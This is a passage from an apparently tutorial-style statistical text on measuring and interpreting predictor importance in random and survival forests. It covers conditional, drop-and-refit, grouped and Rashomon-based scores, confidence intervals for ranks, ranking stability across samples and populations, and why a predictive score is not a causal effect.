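The method depends heavily on the model that predicts donor quality. If that model fits chance patterns, the residuals are too small and donor quality looks less important than it is. If the model is too crude, the residuals still contain information about the recipient. In the researchers' simulations, the false positive rate stayed close to or below the intended 5%, but they tested only ordinary forests with few predictors, not survival forests.

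The researchers suggest that their result might support earlier work questioning why American hospitals reject so many lower-quality kidneys. That seems a stretch, because everyone in the data received a kidney, so the data don't show how long similar patients would have lived if they had kept waiting.

### Leaving the predictor out

Hooker and Mentch recommend either conditional shuffling or removing the predictor and refitting the model. In the three-predictor study, refitting a linear model without isolation raises the coefficient for sleep from 0.28 to 0.50, so sleep replaces most of isolation's contribution to the prediction. The squared error rises by only 0.028, which is isolation's drop-and-refit importance. Removing blood pressure instead raises the error by 0.09.

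Both numbers are exactly half the conditional scores. A refitted model replaces the missing answer with the average for similar patients, while a shuffled model uses the answer of one random similar patient. Shuffling therefore increases the error twice as much, though this factor is exact only for squared error. This may partly explain why scrambling the sleep measures reduced accuracy more than leaving them out in the 2019 study by Wallace and colleagues.

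The method takes a lot of computation, since a study with 47 predictors needs 47 extra forests. Each score is also a small difference in error between two separately grown forests, so chance variation in either forest affects it. Ishwaran and Kogalur's package has a version that needs less computation, called holdout importance. Before growing each tree, the software withholds one or more predictors at random, so the tree cannot split on them. To score isolation, for example, it compares the out-of-bag error of trees grown without isolation with that of trees that could use it. One forest yields a score for every predictor, but it has to be very large. If each tree omits one of 20 predictors, a forest of 1,000 trees contains only about 50 grown without isolation.

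Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, worked out how to do this properly when some patients are censored. They call the score exclusion importance and define it without reference to any particular model:

importance of x = accuracy of the best possible prediction from all predictors − accuracy of the best possible prediction without x

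Accuracy can mean the C-index, the Brier score or the AUC at a chosen time. The AUC is the chance that someone who has had the event by then has a higher predicted risk than someone who has not. The score describes what the population's data can predict (question 2), and a forest is only one way to estimate it.

Their main assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded predictors, the time of censoring is unrelated to the time of the event. Isolated people may drop out more often than others without causing bias if isolation is recorded, but the assumption fails if the sickest people leave for unrecorded reasons. Wolock and colleagues therefore advise including anything that might affect dropout, even if its predictive value is of no interest. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of still being under observation at the chosen time.

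The procedure estimates the risk of the event and the risk of being censored, then uses the censoring estimate to correct errors in the event estimate. It divides the patients into five parts and makes predictions for each part with models fitted to the other four. This step is especially important for survival forests, because in simulations without it, their confidence intervals missed the true importance far more often than they should have.

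To test whether a predictor's importance is zero, Wolock and colleagues also split the patients, measuring the full model's accuracy on one portion and the reduced model's accuracy on another. They acknowledge that this makes small effects harder to detect.

### A useless predictor beside a useful one

Wolock and colleagues compared their method with permutation importance in a simulation with four predictors. Survival time depended on three of them:

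log(survival time) = 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ − 0.15x₃ + noise

The fourth predictor, x₄, had no effect, and its correlation with x₁ was set to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The researchers generated 500 data sets for each combination of correlation and sample size, with sizes ranging from 500 to 3,000 patients. Both methods used random survival forests and the Brier score, and the researchers counted how often each method correctly ranked x₄ last.

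When x₄ was unrelated to x₁, both methods got better at this as the data sets grew. Exclusion importance did about as well at every other correlation. Permutation importance did worse when the correlation was moderate or strong, and at 0.9 its success rate did not appear to improve with more patients. Extrapolation probably explains these worse results, because a tree can split on x₄ in place of x₁.

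For anyone who wants to know whether a predictor can be left out of a questionnaire, this is a strong argument for refitting.

### Who is likely to acquire HIV

A vaccine trial needs participants with a substantial risk of infection, because otherwise too few infections occur to show whether the vaccine works. Wolock and colleagues used their method to find which information predicts that risk. They analyzed data from HVTN 702, an HIV vaccine trial in South Africa that stopped early because the vaccine did not work. The analysis included 5,384 adults aged 18 to 35, followed for a median of 623 days. About 5% received an HIV diagnosis.

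The researchers sorted the predictors into seven groups: region, sex, age, body mass index, sexual health, sexual behavior and housing. In the main analysis, they calculated each group's importance by adding it to a model with only region. In a second analysis, they removed each group from a model with all seven groups.

Sex was the most important predictor both when each group of variables was added to region and when each was removed from the full model. This is unsurprising, since women in the trial acquired HIV at a rate of 4.3 per 100 person-years and men at 1.3. Adding sex to region gave p-values for the AUC of 0.005 at 18 months, 0.012 at 24 and 0.004 at 30. Sexual health, sexual behavior and age came next when added to region, while sexual behavior alone came second when groups were removed from the full model.

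Among men, removing sexual behavior from the full model lowered the C-index by around 0.15 (p = 0.010), a large drop. But only 37 men acquired HIV, so the estimate is very uncertain. Among women, every group of variables had a small score, and no test in the main analysis was significant.

These results suit researchers planning a trial, who can use them to decide which questions are worth asking at enrollment. They would be misleading as a guide to prevention, since a small score for sexual behavior among women does not mean that sex is a minor route of infection.

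### Scoring a group of predictors together

To calculate the joint importance of isolation and sleep, the computer replaces each patient's answers on both with those of one other patient. This keeps each pair of answers realistic while removing both sources of the shared information at once. In the three-predictor study, the joint score is 0.56, while the two separate permutation scores add up to only 0.31.

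The size of the gap depends on c, the correlation between the two predictors. In a linear model, scrambling a term raises the error by twice that term's variance. For the pair, the term is 0.28 × isolation + 0.28 × sleep, and its variance is 1 + c times what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. So the joint score is 1.8 times the sum of the single scores when c is 0.8, and equal to it when c is 0. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) reports the same pattern in simulated forests. The joint score matched the sum for independent predictors in additive models and exceeded it for positively correlated ones.

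Summing works even worse for drop-and-refit scores. Isolation and sleep score 0.028 each, but a model refitted with both removed loses 0.28, five times the sum of their scores.

Mao, He and colleagues (2026) used such sums in *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification*. Their random forest predicted depression risk in 1,096 Chinese college students, of whom 102 were at risk. The model included several questionnaire scores twice, once as a number and once as a yes-or-no flag for a high or low score. The researchers ranked topics by adding up the permutation scores of these versions.

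| Topic | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Social support | 0.0159 | 0.0075 |
| Body-image concern | 0.0123 | 0.0093 |
| Smartphone dependency | 0.0123 | 0.0074 |
| Breakfast skipping | 0.0098 | not in top ten |
| Social jetlag | 0.0068 | 0.0030 |
| Sleep duration | 0.0052 | 0.0021 |

A score and a flag derived from it are highly correlated, so they share importance. In a linear model, the importances of two near-copies add up to only about half the importance that one would have alone. Extrapolation could instead raise their importances, since shuffling one version at a time can pair a very high social support score with a flag for low support.

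Topics in this table therefore can't be compared directly with topics that entered the forest only once. The top three for depression all appeared twice, so if sharing is the main distortion, their lead over breakfast skipping should be even larger. The flags contributed little. When the researchers removed most of them and tested the model on 1,468 students at another university, its AUC for depression was 0.820, compared with 0.813 with the flags.

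Mao and colleagues acknowledge that related variables share information. They jointly shuffled each of eight groups of related variables in the second university's data and reported those results separately. The joint scores are the better basis for comparing topics.

Sums have another problem when groups differ in size. Suppiej, Sigolotto and Malaventura (2026), in *Psychological and lifestyle predictors of paediatric sleep disturbances*, compared 4 measures of anxiety with 14 of lifestyle in 306 children. Anxiety was about twice as important as lifestyle when they summed the importance scores (41.6 to 21.7), and nearly seven times as important when they averaged them (10.4 to 1.55). The researchers warn that the scores are not strictly additive, and for their main comparison they averaged the variables in each domain into a single predictor before growing the forest. This removes the difference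 in group size, but it can hide an important habit among a dozen irrelevant ones.

*Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) describes the trade-off in combining split-based scores within a group of variables. A sum favors large groups, an average penalizes groups in which only a few members matter, and a maximum reflects only the strongest member.

Survival forests can calculate joint importance directly. *Random Forests for Time-Fixed and Time-Dependent Predictors* (Devaux, Proust-Lima and Genuer, 2024) describes the R package DynForest, which does this by shuffling every variable in a user-defined group and measuring error with the integrated Brier score. Users should define the groups before seeing any scores, as Wolock and colleagues did, because otherwise they could easily assemble a group that scores highest.

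Joint scores have weaknesses too. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) reports a simulation with three groups that mattered equally for the outcome but differed in how closely their members were correlated. Groups with less correlated members got lower joint scores, and this effect was stronger in the random forest than in a support vector machine. Fifteen closely related sleep questions could therefore outscore an equally important but less correlated set of questions about daily habits. A joint score also cannot show which member of the group matters.

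### Removing competitors, and comparing patients directly

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, treat low scores for correlated predictors as a mistake to correct. To score isolation, they remove every predictor correlated with it among people with the same outcome. They then grow one forest on the remaining predictors and another on those predictors plus isolation. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two forests.

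Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with 7 measurements of kernels from 3 types of wheat. Compactness, which is calculated from a kernel's area and perimeter, had an ordinary importance close to zero, and the correction raised it slightly. The scores for area, perimeter and groove length rose much more. They also tried sorting the predictors into fixed groups, but this worked less well. The groups did not link groove length to area and perimeter, so the score for groove length did not change.

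In the three-predictor study, their procedure removes sleep and then finds that adding isolation lowers the error by 0.25. Sleep also scores 0.25 when isolation is absent. The two scores total 0.50, but isolation and sleep together lower the error by only 0.28, so most of the information is counted twice. Zhou and colleagues concede a slight overestimate, which they expect to be negligible when the remaining predictors predict well, but it is not slight here, with a correlation of 0.8.

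The method would also give a high score to a useless predictor such as Wolock's x₄, because it removes x₁, the predictor whose information x₄ copies. Looking for correlations among people with the same outcome can also make unrelated risk factors correlated. Among people who died young, for example, those with normal blood pressure are more likely to have had some other risk factor. The paper's examples are classification tasks, and a survival version would need a different measure of accuracy.

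The varPro method, introduced by Lu and Ishwaran (2024) in *Model-Independent Variable Selection via the Rule-Based Variable Priority*, avoids both artificial patients and refitting. It uses trees only to generate rules, which are sets of conditions such as "over 75, sleeps badly, lives alone". Suppose the patients who meet this rule live on average for 3.2 of the next five years. VarPro then drops the condition on living alone. If all patients over 75 who sleep badly, including those who live alone, live on average for 3.7 of those years, the difference of 0.5 years measures what living alone adds to that rule. The importance score combines such differences over many rules.

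The comparison uses only real patients, so it involves no extrapolation. The researcher must choose a quantity to average, rather than a measure of prediction error such as the C-index or the Brier score. For survival, Lu and Ishwaran suggest the average time lived up to some limit, and note that the important predictors may change with the limit. For example, the variables that matter in the first year after a breast cancer diagnosis may differ from those that matter later. Lu and Ishwaran also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the score of an irrelevant variable shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

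VarPro is closer to conditional than to permutation importance, because the rule still restricts the other predictors to a range. If nearly everyone over 75 who sleeps badly also lives alone, dropping the condition on living alone adds few new patients, so the average hardly changes.

### Four scores for isolation

The table gives the scores from the three-predictor study. In the last row, the model includes a predictor but nothing correlated with it, as in Zhou and colleagues' method.

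| What the computer does | Isolation | Blood pressure | Isolation and sleep together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles among all patients | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Shuffles among similar patients | 0.056 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Leaves out and refits | 0.028 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Adds to a model without correlated predictors | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

All of these numbers are correct and come from the same data. Someone checking how much an existing model relies on the isolation answers would use 0.15. A clinic that already records sleep and is considering dropping the isolation question would use 0.028. A clinic with room for only one of the two questions would use 0.25, and one that might drop both topics would use 0.28. Blood pressure scores higher than isolation in three rows and lower in the fourth, and it scores lower than the pair in all four. Bladen and colleagues, who analyzed both permutation and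 drop-and-refit scores, deliberately do not recommend one over the other.

Conditional and drop-and-refit scores can hide a real factor when the data also contain a near-duplicate of it. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls this correlation bias, and another of Wolock and colleagues' simulations gives an example from survival data. The predictor x₁ affected survival time and x₆ did not, but in one version of the simulation the two had a correlation of 0.7. The table gives the true exclusion importance, measured by the AUC at an early time point.

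| Predictors removed | x₁ and x₆ unrelated | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.117 | 0.051 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | not given | 0.116 |

The effect of x₁ on survival was the same in both versions, but its importance fell by more than half because a useless variable carried some of the same information. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports similar drops in importance at a correlation of 0.8 for both drop-and-refit scores and Shapley values.

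The objection is right that a low score is poor evidence that a factor does not matter. Deleting predictors because their scores are low can also make predictions worse. If isolation and sleep had a correlation of 0.95, each would have a drop-and-refit score of 0.006, and a researcher who deleted every predictor scoring below 0.01 would delete both. The model would then lose 0.26, nearly three times the loss from deleting blood pressure alone. Removing predictors one at a time and regrowing the forest after each removal, as Gregorutti and colleagues did, prevents this.

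But the exclusion importance of 0.051 still correctly measures how much accuracy is lost if a study that records x₆ stops recording x₁. The exclusion score for x₆ is zero, while a permutation score could easily have made x₆ look useful. The joint score of 0.116 also reflects the predictive information that x₁ shares with x₆, which the single score leaves out. Wolock and colleagues suggest scoring groups when they expect predictors to be correlated. A paper that reports a low conditional score for isolation should therefore also report a joint score for isolation and the predictors it overlaps with.

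*Feature Importance* (2023) describes a decorrelated score, which is meant to remove the effect of correlation. It is the value that drop-and-refit importance would have if isolation were unrelated to the other predictors but had the same effect on the prediction. In the three-predictor study this is 0.077, close to the 0.09 for blood pressure. Calculating it requires predictions for isolated people who sleep well and sociable people who sleep badly, and at a correlation of 0.8 the data contain few of either. If the correlation were perfect there would be none, and the paper concludes that isolation's importance could not then be estimated. A larger sample from the same population would not help in that case, and the researchers would have to find such people elsewhere.

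## Whether the ranking holds in another sample, model or population

A published ranking usually comes from one forest grown on one group of patients, so it could change even if the same kind of importance score is used. Another random seed, or another sample of patients from the same population, would give somewhat different scores (sampling stability). Another model might predict equally well while relying on different predictors (model stability). In another country or age group, the predictors may vary more or less, which changes their scores even if their links with survival are the same (population stability).

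### The same patients, a different seed

Growing a forest and shuffling both involve random draws, so two runs on the same data give slightly different scores. Growing enough trees removes nearly all of these differences.

The number of trees needed depends on the data. Lange, Gültas and colleagues (2025), in *optRF*, grew forests ten times on each of 45 genetic data sets from crops and chickens and measured how well the ten sets of scores agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.38 with 500 trees, the default in several packages, and 0.96 with the number their software recommended. In a maize data set with 264 observations and 1,134 genetic markers, they selected the top 5% of markers in each run. The share of selected markers that appeared in all ten selections was 14% with 500 trees and 74% with 17,000.

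These are extreme cases, because every data set had more variables than observations. A clinical study with 40 predictors and several thousand patients should need far fewer trees. Two of the wheat data sets had the same 11,089 markers, but the one with 61 observations needed 75,000 trees and the one with 759 needed 9,000. A research team can check its forest by regrowing it with a few different seeds. If the rankings agree, the forest is large enough, though a different group of patients could still produce a different ranking.

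### A different sample of patients

Statisticians usually use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result would vary between samples. It redraws the patients at random with replacement and repeats the whole analysis. Ishwaran and Lu (2018), in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*, explain why this fails for importance scores. Each tree already draws its own resample, so the patients are drawn twice. If a patient appears twice after the first round, one copy may be used to grow a tree and the other to test it, which makes the tree look more accurate than it is. After two rounds, only about 16.4% of patients are truly out-of-bag for a given tree, compared with the usual 36.8%. A corrected bootstrap that tests only on those patients works, but it is hundreds of times slower than the method Ishwaran and Lu recommend.

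That method, called subsampling, uses much smaller groups:

1. Calculate the importance scores from a forest grown on all n patients.
2. Draw b patients without replacement, with b about √n, and calculate the scores again from a forest grown only on them.
3. Repeat step 2 at least 100 times.
4. Measure how widely the small-group scores spread, and scale the result down, because scores from n patients vary less than scores from b patients.

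The version they prefer, the delete-d jackknife, uses this formula:

variance of the score = b/(n − b) × average of (small-group score − full score)²

Suppose a study has 2,500 patients, so each small group has b = 50, and isolation has an importance score of 0.060 in the full forest. Its scores in the small groups average 0.020, because a forest grown on 50 people detects less, with a standard deviation of 0.050. The average squared distance from 0.060 is 0.050² + 0.040², or 0.0041. Multiplying by 50/2,450 gives a variance of 0.000084 and a standard error of 0.0091. The 95% interval is 0.060 ± 1.96 × 0.0091, or 0.042 to 0.078. A simpler version measures the spread around the small-group average instead of the full-forest score, which here would give a standard error of 0.0071 and a narrower interval.

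Ishwaran and Lu tested these methods on simulated data, including 12 regression problems with 250 observations and 20 predictors each. A 90% interval should contain the true score 90% of the time. For weak and irrelevant predictors, all the methods' intervals were too wide. Ishwaran and Lu consider this an advantage because it makes irrelevant predictors less likely to be mistaken for relevant ones. For strong predictors, the simpler version's intervals were too narrow when each group had only about 16 observations. With groups of about 63, its intervals in the regression problems contained the true score 92% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the other methods. Three survival simulations showed a similar pattern.

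The "true score" here is the value that the permutation score approaches as the numbers of patients and trees increase without limit. Bénard and colleagues showed that this limit can be the wrong quantity for correlated predictors, so even a narrow interval may surround a score that extrapolation has inflated. The survival simulations also used only independent predictors, so they do not show how well the intervals work for isolation and sleep.

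The intervals also assume that scores follow a bell curve from sample to sample. Ishwaran and Lu had no proof of this, though their simulations supported it. *A Central Limit Theorem for the permutation importance measure* (2024) later gave a theoretical result of this kind.

They applied the method to 2,231 patients with heart failure, of whom 742 died during an average follow-up of five years. Of 39 variables, blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function), exercise time and peak oxygen use had the highest scores, with intervals well above zero. Sex had only a moderate score, but its interval also excluded zero. Each small group contained √n patients, here about 47, of whom roughly 16 would have died. Groups this small could be a problem for rare predictors. In the 2019 sleep study by Wallace and colleagues, √n is 93, and a group of that size would include about three current smokers.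 A forest can learn almost nothing about smoking from three people, so an interval for smoking would need larger groups.

One function in the randomForestSRC package does the calculation. Ishwaran and Kogalur, in *subsample.rfsrc*, warn that the function standardizes the scores by default when printing them, so the printed numbers may not match the raw scores in the same paper. *Variable selection in social-environmental data* uses the intervals to choose predictors and widens them to allow for the number tested. With 47 predictors, each would need a 99.9% interval that excludes zero, instead of a 95% interval.

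### Intervals for ranks

An interval that excludes zero supports the claim that a predictor helps the forest, but not that it ranks third. Suppose isolation scores 0.030 and sleep 0.020, each with a standard error of 0.004. Their 95% intervals, 0.022 to 0.038 and 0.012 to 0.028, overlap, but whether the order is reliable depends on how the two scores are correlated across samples. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.0025, and the gap of 0.010 is about four times as large. If the correlation is −0.8, the standard error is 0.0076, and the order could easily be due to chance. A negative correlation is plausible for predictors that carry the same information, because in samples where the trees split more often on sleep, they split less often on isolation.

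Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, turn such comparisons into intervals for the ranks themselves. They test every pair of predictors and adjust the p-values for the number of tests. For each predictor they then count how many others score clearly higher and how many clearly lower:

best possible rank = 1 + number of predictors that score clearly higher

worst possible rank = number of predictors − number that score clearly lower

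Suppose a study has five predictors, of which age scores clearly higher than the rest, eye color scores clearly lower, and the tests cannot separate isolation, sleep and blood pressure. Each of those three could rank anywhere from 1 + 1 = 2 to 5 − 1 = 4, so the paper should report "second to fourth" for all of them, whatever the order of their scores. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) similarly suggests reporting tiers of predictors when neighbors in the ranking are too close to separate.

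Neuhof and Benjamini illustrate the problem with data on bicycle rentals. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations and used each sample to rank the predictors of a single model. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, which swapped month and working day, appeared in 29.1%. They also found that simply redrawing the data and recording the range of ranks gives intervals that miss the true ranks.

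Their method treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from growing a forest on different patients. Ishwaran and Lu's subsampling includes that variation and should work equally well on the difference between two scores.

### Equally accurate models

Even a large sample from one population would not guarantee a single ranking, because different models can predict equally well but rank the variables differently. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

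Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a range instead of one score. They first define a model's reliance on a predictor as a ratio:

reliance = error with the predictor scrambled ÷ error with it intact

A model's reliance on a predictor is 1 if scrambling the predictor's values doesn't change the model's error, and 2 if scrambling them doubles it. The predictor's model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's.

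The isolation and sleep example shows how wide the range can be. The table compares three linear models of this example. The correlation is again 0.8, the outcome's variance is set to 1, and blood pressure is left out.

| Model | Error | Reliance on isolation | Reliance on sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 × isolation + 0.28 × sleep | 0.72 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 × sleep | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 × isolation | 0.75 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

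If the researcher accepts any model whose error is within 0.03 of the best, all three qualify. Reliance on isolation among the accepted models therefore ranges from 1.00 or lower to at least 1.67. One analyst could truthfully report that their model does not use isolation, and another that scrambling isolation raises their model's error by two thirds. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the best model would have an error of 0.50, and leaving out isolation would raise it to 0.75, far outside the margin. Every accepted model would have a reliance on isolation of at least 1.6.

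So the lower end of the range is more informative for showing that a predictor matters, because if it is well above 1, every good model of that type relies on the predictor. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model of that type makes much use of the predictor. The range depends on the margin and the type of model, both of which the researcher chooses.

Finding the range requires a search through all the good models. Fisher and colleagues provide procedures for linear models and a more flexible family based on them, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. *Rashomon perspective for measuring uncertainty in the survival predictive maintenance models* (2025) defines the set of good models for survival data, with error based on the C-index or the Brier score. A research team using a survival forest could approximate the range by fitting forests with several settings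 and a few other kinds of model, keeping those with nearly the lowest error, and reporting the lowest and highest importance scores. This range would be too narrow because the team would have tried only some of the good models, but it would still reveal predictors like isolation in the table.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the predictor ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from 10,000 nearly optimal trees, for each of several dozen samples and data sets. The two rankings agreed well (a Kendall's τ of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same order) in only five data sets. The top five predictors were largely the same in 19. A forest averages many trees, so its ranking is probably more stable than a single tree's.

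*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which deals with sampling and model choice together. It resamples the data many times, finds the good models for each resample and collects a predictor's importance across all of them.

### Five models of heart failure

*High-dimensional machine learning models for prediction of heart failure* (Kok, Suthahar and colleagues, 2025) compares five models fitted to the same UK Biobank participants. The study followed 266,306 women and 212,061 men without known heart failure for up to ten years, during which 2,894 women and 4,213 men developed it. More than 400 predictors were available. One Cox model used all of them, and two used only the 15 to 18 that an automatic procedure selected most consistently. The other two models were a random survival forest and boosted trees, which are added one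 at a time to correct the errors of earlier trees.

On participants held back for testing, the five models for each sex had C-indexes of 0.78 to 0.80 in men and 0.80 to 0.82 in women. Together, the models' lists of their 15 most important predictors contained 34 different predictors in men and 41 in women. Only age, other heart disease and cystatin-C, a blood marker of kidney function, appeared on all five lists for both sexes.

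The table shows where some predictors ranked for men in four of the models. A dash means the predictor was outside the top 15. The C-indices are for the smaller subset of men on which the researchers calculated importance.

| | Cox, all predictors | Cox, selected predictors | Survival forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Age | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Other heart disease | 1 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
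| Cystatin-C | 13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Number of medications | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waist circumference | – | 1 | – | 12 |
| Never smoked | 4 | – | – | – |
| People in household | – | – | 3 | – |
| Sleep duration | – | – | 9 | – |

In men, the forest ranked household size and sleep above smoking, while the full Cox model ranked smoking above both. A reader's conclusion about which matters more for men's hearts would therefore depend on which list they read. In women, sleep duration ranked third in the forest and outside the top 15 in every other model, while having nobody close to confide in ranked tenth in the full Cox model and appeared on no other list.

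Part of the disagreement comes from using a different measure of importance for each type of model. Kok and colleagues ranked predictors by p-value in the Cox models, by permutation importance in the forest and by gain, the improvement from a predictor's splits, in the boosted trees. These measures could rank predictors differently even if the models relied on the same ones. It would be fairer to shuffle each predictor in the same test patients and record the fall in the C-index for every model.

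Kok and colleagues conclude that machine learning models reveal insights that would otherwise go unnoticed, but their results give a reason to doubt that sleep duration is an example. The forest and the boosted trees performed about as well when trained on only the selected predictors as when trained on all of them, and sleep duration was not in the top 15 of either selected Cox model. In this cohort, sleep duration probably adds little that other predictors cannot replace.

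### Another population

A permutation score depends on how much the predictor varies among the participants, and in a linear model it is proportional to the predictor's variance. Suppose the participants' ages are spread evenly from 50 to 100 in one study and from 65 to 70 in another, and each year of age adds the same amount to the risk in both. The variance of age, and therefore its importance score, is 100 times as large in the first study.

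Yan (2025), in *Revisiting the social determinants of health with explainable AI*, ranked predictors of death among people over 50 in three surveys: the Health and Retirement Study in the United States (13,210 people), the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (17,818) and the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing (8,389). The best of the 13 methods tested was a form of boosted trees, not a survival forest, and it predicted whether a person would die within the follow-up period. Yan measured each predictor's importance by its mean absolute Shapley value across participants.

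The table gives the ranks of predictors that exceeded Yan's cutoff in at least two of the surveys. A dash means the predictor fell below the cutoff or was not available.

| Predictor | United States | Europe | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gender | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Little or no vigorous activity | 4 | – | 3 |
| Past smoking | 5 | – | 8 |
| Income | 6 | – | 4 |
| Wealth | 7 | 4 | – |
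| Current smoking | – | 3 | 7 |

Only age and gender kept their places in the ranking. The other predictors together added little predictive accuracy. A model with only age and gender had an AUC of 0.790 in the American data, 0.806 in the European and 0.818 in the English. Adding all the other predictors raised these figures by 0.030, 0.009 and 0.014.

Yan attributes the high rank of current smoking in Europe to the share of smokers, which was 48% in the European sample, 12% in the American one and 18% in the English one. The arithmetic supports this. For a yes-or-no predictor in a simple additive model, the average size of the Shapley value is 2p(1 − p) times the difference the predictor makes to the prediction, where p is the share of people who have it. That factor is 0.50 in the European sample and 0.21 in the American one, so smoking would score more than twice as high in Europe even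 if it were equally dangerous in both places. But 48% is surprisingly high for current smoking among Europeans over 50. If the survey's variable also counted some former smokers, the rank partly reflects how the researchers coded the question.

The ranking also depends on which questions a survey asks. Yan suggests that income ranked higher in England than in the United States because the English model had no measure of wealth, which overlaps with income. Results were steadier when the predictors were grouped, with demographic and socioeconomic factors contributing most to prediction in all three surveys. Importance also changed with age within each survey. Health behaviors mattered less for predicting death among the oldest participants, possibly because few of them can still exercise vigorously, which leaves little variation for a model to use.

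Differences between populations are hard to separate from differences in sample size. The dementia rankings by Weiss and colleagues differed between Black and white participants, but the forest for Black men was grown on data from only about 360 people. *Do machine learning models really encode cross-cultural lifestyle-health differences?* describes a check for this, using student cohorts from India and Japan. The Indian cohort was about eight times as large as the Japanese cohort of 70, so the researchers drew 300 random subsamples of 70 people from it and grew a new forest on each. If a predictor's importance in Japan lies within the range that covers 95% of these subsamples, the difference between the countries could be due to sample size alone.

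### What a paper should report

To let readers check a ranking, a paper should first report what they need to repeat the calculation, including the software version, number of trees, seed, error measure and its unit, and importance method, since "anti" and "permute" can rank predictors differently. It should also report the importance scores with their intervals and the subsample size. If the data cannot separate adjacent predictors in the ranking, the paper should group them in a tier.

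Readers also need results from at least one other model that predicts about as well, scored in the same way on the same patients. This comparison takes a few lines of code and would have made the heart failure lists much easier to interpret.

The most useful addition for comparison with other populations is a table of how much each predictor varies in the sample, giving the percentage of people with each yes-or-no characteristic and the standard deviation of each measurement. If smoking ranks third in one country and twentieth in another, readers can then check whether smoking rates differ before concluding that smoking matters more in the first country.

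## Predictive importance and causal effect

Getting from a high importance score to advice on what to change takes several steps, shown here for social isolation:

1. Isolation has a high importance score.
2. So isolation carries information about who will die.
3. So isolation raises the risk of death.
4. Doctors, families or public services can reduce isolation.
5. So reducing isolation would prevent deaths.

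A high score usually means that a predictor carries information, although extrapolation can inflate the score of a useless one. A predictor can also get a positive score when it is unrelated to the outcome on its own. Suppose a study of diabetes records blood sugar and whether each patient has just eaten. People who have just eaten are no more likely to have diabetes, but high blood sugar is stronger evidence of diabetes in someone who has not just eaten. A forest therefore predicts better with both facts than with blood sugar alone, and the record of eating gets a positive score. *cc-Shapley* (2026) calls such a variable a suppressor and argues that nobody can interpret these scores without causal knowledge.

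Most bad advice comes from assuming that an informative predictor also affects the risk. The wording of explanations encourages this assumption. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) discusses software that predicts long-term unemployment and lists being 56 or over as a reason for a high score. Being 56 or over does raise the score, but readers easily take the explanation to mean that age itself keeps people out of work, which may or may not be true.

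### A predictor that does nothing

Imagine 1,000 people in their seventies, half of them frail. Frail people find it hard to go out, so 60% of them are isolated, compared with 20% of the others. Over ten years, 40% of the frail people and 10% of the others die, whether or not they are isolated.

| | Isolated | Deaths | Not isolated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 300 | 120 | 200 | 80 |
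| Not frail | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 400 | 130 (32.5%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |

Isolated people die more often, so isolation helps to predict death. The C-index compares each of the 250 people who died with each of the 750 who survived. In 62,400 of these 187,500 pairs, only the person who died was isolated, and in 32,400 only the survivor was. The remaining pairs are ties, which count half, so the C-index is 0.58.

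If isolation were the only predictor, shuffling it would lower the C-index to 0.50, so its importance would be 0.08. That is a large score, since the number of cancerous lymph nodes, the leading predictor in the 2008 breast cancer analysis, scored 0.037.

Yet ending isolation would not save anybody, because the 300 frail people who were isolated would still be frail and 120 of them would still die. Isolation is a proxy for frailty, which raises the risk of death. Frailty is also a confounder, because it influences both isolation and death and so makes them associated.

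Public health researchers often calculate a population attributable fraction, the share of deaths that would not occur if everybody had the death rate of the unexposed. Here it is (25% − 20%)/25% = 20%, or 50 deaths. These deaths are preventable only if isolation causes the whole difference in death rates, and in this example it causes none of it.

If the study records frailty, a model with frailty alone has a C-index of 0.70, and adding isolation leaves it at 0.70, so isolation's drop-and-refit importance falls to zero. In this case, a researcher who measured the confounder would correctly conclude from the scores that isolation has no causal effect.

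Real studies measure frailty badly, though. Suppose a nurse judges in a few minutes whether each person is frail and correctly classifies 80% of the people in each group. The table shows how many die over ten years.

| Nurse's judgment | Isolated | Not isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 37.7% | 30.0% |
| Not frail | 22.9% | 13.3% |

Isolated people now seem to be at higher risk than other people the nurse puts in the same category. A forest would give isolation a positive conditional score, and a Cox model would give it a hazard ratio above 1 "after adjustment for frailty". Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. It is a reason for caution about any small effect that remains after adjustment, because nearly every health measure in a survey is about as crude as the nurse's judgment.

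### The same numbers with a real cause

Suppose instead that the two rows of the first table are people who sleep badly and people who sleep well, and that isolation causes bad sleep. Three quarters of isolated people sleep badly, compared with a third of the others, and deaths depend only on sleep.

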